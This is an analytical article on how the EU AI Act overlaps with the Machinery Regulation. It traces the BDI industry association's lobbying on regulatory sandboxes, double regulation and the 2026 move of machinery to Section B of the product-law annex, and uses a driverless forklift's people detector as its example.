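The BDI's 2021 article linked its complaint about the high-risk class to a demand for more help with innovation. The BDI welcomed the Commission's plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before selling it. But it said the plan did "not go far enough", without specifying what was missing.

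The draft allowed but did not require member states to set up sandboxes. Participants remained liable for any damage, and the authorities kept all their powers to intervene. The Bundesrat thought sandboxes could reduce legal uncertainty, perhaps the biggest obstacle for smaller companies, and wanted them allowed in every sector where a member state considered them useful. The national AI associations, including the KI Bundesverband, were also interested in practical support such as data, know-how and computing power.

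The Council of the EU expanded the sandbox scheme to include real-world tests. According to its press release, it also wanted to allow some of these tests outside sandboxes, subject to safeguards. The Parliament required every member state to have at least one sandbox.

The adopted Act contains both ideas. Each member state must set up at least one sandbox, alone or with others, and small companies and start-ups get priority access, generally free of charge. Participants are still liable for damage, but authorities may not fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This improves on the draft for start-ups that fear an expensive mistake.

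Manufacturers benefited less from the rules on testing outside sandboxes, because these covered only Annex III systems, such as shift-planning software, and not AI in products such as boilers. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU extended the rules to products under Section A of the annex that lists product laws. For products under Section B, which now include machinery, each member state decides whether to allow such tests.

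The 2026 law also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox, an idea the BDI had welcomed in February. But the sandbox is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. The first group excludes AI related to products under the product-law annex. Most manufacturers will therefore depend on the national sandboxes, whose deadline the legislators moved from August 2026 to August 2027.

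## Overlap between the AI Act and machinery law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), published on the same day as the proposed AI Act, was meant to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Commission's announcement, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), described the machinery rules as a complement to the AI Act.

The news site EUbusiness reported that the AI Act would address the safety risks of an AI system, while machinery law would ensure that manufacturers integrated the system safely into the whole machine. Companies would need "only one single conformity assessment". Much of the later dispute was about how much that assessment would have to cover.

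### Machinery law for machines that learn

The EU finished its new machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, before the AI Act. Known as the Machinery Regulation, it dates from 14 June 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the old directive, which has no rules on machine learning. The new regulation's recitals cite a February 2020 Commission report that found gaps in how product safety law, including the directive, covers AI and robotics.

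The regulation's requirements refer to "self-evolving behaviour" rather than to AI. If a safety function uses machine learning and has such behaviour, a notified body must always check it. The legislators reasoned that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to other devices, all of which can make accidents more likely or more serious. When the manufacturer builds the system into a machine, the notified body checks only that system. Manufacturers can check most other machines themselves.

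The regulation also sets requirements for how self-evolving machines work:

- The risk assessment must include hazards from behaviour that the manufacturer intends the machine to develop after sale.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Its safety software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

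Changes to settings or rules must not create hazards, whether an operator makes them or the machine does so while learning.

### A forklift under both laws

A driverless forklift might operate in a warehouse where people also walk, using cameras and a neural network to detect them and trigger the brake. Machinery law allows either a closed-off zone around such a vehicle or devices that detect people and obstacles, though some risks call for both. If the aisles cannot be closed off, safety depends on the detector. At two metres per second, the forklift travels one metre for every half-second the network takes to detect someone.

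The detector is clearly a safety component, so it is high-risk under the AI Act if machinery law also requires a third-party check. That depends on whether the network counts as self-evolving. A network that keeps learning in the warehouse does, but a manufacturer may well freeze the network before sale, and it is uncertain whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

According to a recital, the outside check should not apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the rule as covering behaviour learned in training as well as behaviour learned later. Certifiers have a commercial interest in that reading, but it fits the legislators' reasons, because a frozen network is as opaque and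 as dependent on its data as one that keeps learning.

If Intertek is wrong, a forklift maker that builds its own frozen detector into its forklifts can check it alone, and the detector is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. A supplier selling the same detector separately could check it alone only if it followed standards covering all the relevant requirements, because machinery law lists devices for detecting people among the products subject to that condition.

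Assuming the detector is high-risk, the table compares the duties its maker would have had if both laws had applied in full, as planned under the 2024 AI Act.

| Duty | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risks to health and safety | Also risks to fundamental rights |
| Training data | No specific rule | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Logs | Safety decisions for one year; software versions for five | Relevant events, for at least six months |
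| Human control | A supervisor can stop the forklift, restart it or move it to safety | People must also understand the system's limits and be able to override it |
| Accuracy | Faults and errors must not create hazards | An appropriate level, stated in the instructions |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of safety software against tampering | Also protection against attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data |
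| Documents | Technical file, instructions, declaration of conformity | The same kinds of document, with more about the AI |

The proposed AI Act and machinery law both require a risk assessment, logs, protection against attacks and a technical file. The same notified body could check compliance with both, provided it was qualified under each.

The two laws differ most clearly on training data. Suppose the manufacturer trained the network mostly on photographs of workers standing upright in bright vests, so that it often misses someone kneeling in a dark coat. Machinery law requires the forklift to be safe, and a good test of the finished vehicle might reveal the problem. But if the testers also stand upright in bright vests, the forklift will pass. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for such gaps in the data itself.

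The logging requirements overlap more but serve different purposes. Under machinery law, the record of safety decisions exists only to prove conformity when an authority asks. Under the AI Act, the provider also uses logs to monitor the system after sale, for example to check whether the forklift brakes late in one poorly lit aisle.

In its 2023 paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, the BDI warned that some processes are too fast for direct human oversight and that human intervention can even be dangerous. It feared a "de-facto ban" on highly automated uses. A person could not approve each braking decision of an automated forklift in time, but a supervisor can also exercise oversight by reviewing near misses and taking the forklift out of service. The BDI accepted that the Parliament text adapted the oversight duty to the context and the level of automation.

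### The charge of double regulation

The available evidence does not show what the BDI's 2021 position paper said about machinery law. For comparison, VDMA complained in September 2021 that AI in safety components would be classed as high-risk even where the Machinery Directive already covered the machine. It called the classification exaggerated and warned that it would create more work for manufacturers. VDMA was right about the extra work, but its point about existing law was weaker because the directive had no specific requirements for safety functions that had learned from data.

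By September 2023 the BDI was making a similar complaint. It said there were "overlaps and occasional contradictions" between the AI Act and other laws, including sectoral safety rules, and wanted the legislators to remove them. It also wanted separate treatment for sectors with strict rules of their own, but its examples were medical devices and aviation, not machinery.

The two laws define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a part that a company sells separately, while under the AI Act it can also be built in. The forklift maker's own detector is therefore a safety component only under the AI Act. A manufacturer could also have had to revise the same technical file twice in just over six months, because the Machinery Regulation was to apply from 20 January 2027 and the AI Act's rules for products from 2 August 2027.

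The EU's official reply is that the two laws complement each other. In a recital to the 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the legislators listed the risks specific to AI as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks and lack of transparency, and concluded that the AI Act adds to product law "without duplicating" it. That is convincing for training data, but less so for cybersecurity and logging, where the Machinery Regulation already has detailed rules.

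### Combined procedures in the 2024 Act

The Council and the Parliament both left machinery in Section A of the product-law annex, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Section B covered products including cars, aircraft and trains, to which those requirements apply only through sector law.

The Council and the Parliament both tried to reduce the repetition instead. The Council text allowed companies to include the AI checks in a risk management process they already had under another EU law. The Parliament took a similar approach, and the BDI welcomed its reference to existing risk management systems.

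The Parliament went further in Article 8. If a product law in Section A already addressed one of the AI Act's requirements, including for the AI component, a manufacturer would meet that requirement by following the product law. The Parliament wanted to add any missing requirements to the product law.

The BDI "strongly" objected to the Parliament's change and preferred the Commission's or the Council's version. It feared "interference with existing Union Harmonisation Legislation" and more overlaps and friction with the New Legislative Framework. This is surprising because the amendment would have let manufacturers rely on the law they already knew. The BDI may have been more worried about the plan to put new AI requirements into established product laws. If so, it had changed its mind by 2026, when it asked for such an integration.

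The 2024 Act kept machinery in Section A and required full compliance with both laws, but Article 8(2) let manufacturers integrate the AI tests, reports and documents into those they already needed for the product. Other articles allowed the same for risk management and quality management. Machinery law also provides for one declaration of conformity where several EU laws apply to a machine. The forklift maker could therefore have prepared one risk assessment, one technical file and one declaration, as the Commission had promised in 2021, though each would have been longer.

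### How machinery left Section A

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal offered more time and some simplification but did not move machinery to Section B. In its paper of 23 February 2026, the BDI therefore listed a solution to the overlap among the things still missing.

The BDI wanted to merge the two sections and apply "the more flexible Section B logic" to every product in the annex. It argued that AI standards were progressing slowly and that manufacturers could not tell whether they would conflict with existing product standards. Companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and introducing even one usually takes at least 12 months. The BDI also said notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity. Cars were a poor example, since their rules were already in Section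 B.

In a press statement during the negotiations, the BDI focused on machines. Its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, criticised "double regulation" and a "second layer of scrutiny" for industrial AI. He called for "no parallel documentation or conformity obligations" and wanted the AI Act to exclude applications already covered by machinery law entirely. This overstated the problem, because the 2024 Act did not require parallel documentation. The BDI had a stronger case on standards, because combining documents helps little when the standards for their contents are late.

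The product-law annex became one of the hardest parts of the negotiations. Legislators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the annex delayed it, according to a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, called the transfer of machinery to Section B the agreement's "most structurally significant change".

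On 16 June the European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In its press release, *AI Act* (2026), the Parliament promised "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". The law is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

### What the 2026 law changed

With machinery in Section B, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to the forklift. Article 6(1) still applies, so the manufacturer must consult the AI Act to find out whether the detector is high-risk. The uncertainty about frozen networks therefore remains.

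If the detector is high-risk, its AI requirements will come from machinery law. The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and their level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

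So the transfer changes which law contains the requirements more than it changes their content, and it also delays them. From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, the forklift maker has to follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules for self-evolving systems, but no specific rule on training data. Once the new requirements apply, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until the machinery sector has its own.

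Under the AI Act's narrower definition of "safety component", a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that merely chooses the shortest route for the forklift would normally be exempt, but it might still count if a fault could send the forklift into a walkway at full speed. The people detector remains a safety component.

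Lifts, pressure equipment, toys, medical devices and other products stay in Section A, but where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching AI Act requirement, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. It must also publish guidelines on combining procedures by 1 August 2027 and request standards that help companies comply with both laws.

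The high-risk rules for products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment software, will apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

### Open questions and unmet demands

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an assessment by a French occupational risk body, says the change reorganises duties rather than removing them. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes into the delegated acts. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements almost word for word, machine builders will gain little beyond having them in one law. If it adapts them heavily, they may become easier to apply to a machine such as a forklift, but the Commission will also have more room to weaken them.

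Workers have a more specific reason for concern because Article 26 of the AI Act no longer applies to AI covered by machinery law. That article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, and it is not among those the Commission must carry over. The Machinery Regulation is not an obvious place for such a duty, since it deals mainly with how manufacturers design and build machines. Employers must still consult workers about new technology under general EU law on safety at work, but that law does not deal specifically with AI.

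The BDI responds to concerns about weaker protection by arguing that manufacturers would still follow binding safety rules. In its February paper, it said the aim was to align functioning product laws with the AI Act, not to reopen them. It also wanted to prohibit sector rules from going beyond the AI Act, so that manufacturers would not face a different standard in each sector. The legislators required a consistent level of protection for machinery but did not explicitly ban stricter rules.

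The BDI also failed to get the whole annex moved to Section B. It had asked for 24 more months for all high-risk systems, and for a separate, faster law on the deadlines. It did get fixed dates for the rules to start, which the Commission had planned to trigger by its own decision. The legislators kept the technology-based codes for notified bodies, which the BDI had wanted to delete because it thought they would fragment the system. They also kept the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which the BDI considered a duplicate of the data protection impact assessment. However, they allowed organisations to reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment.
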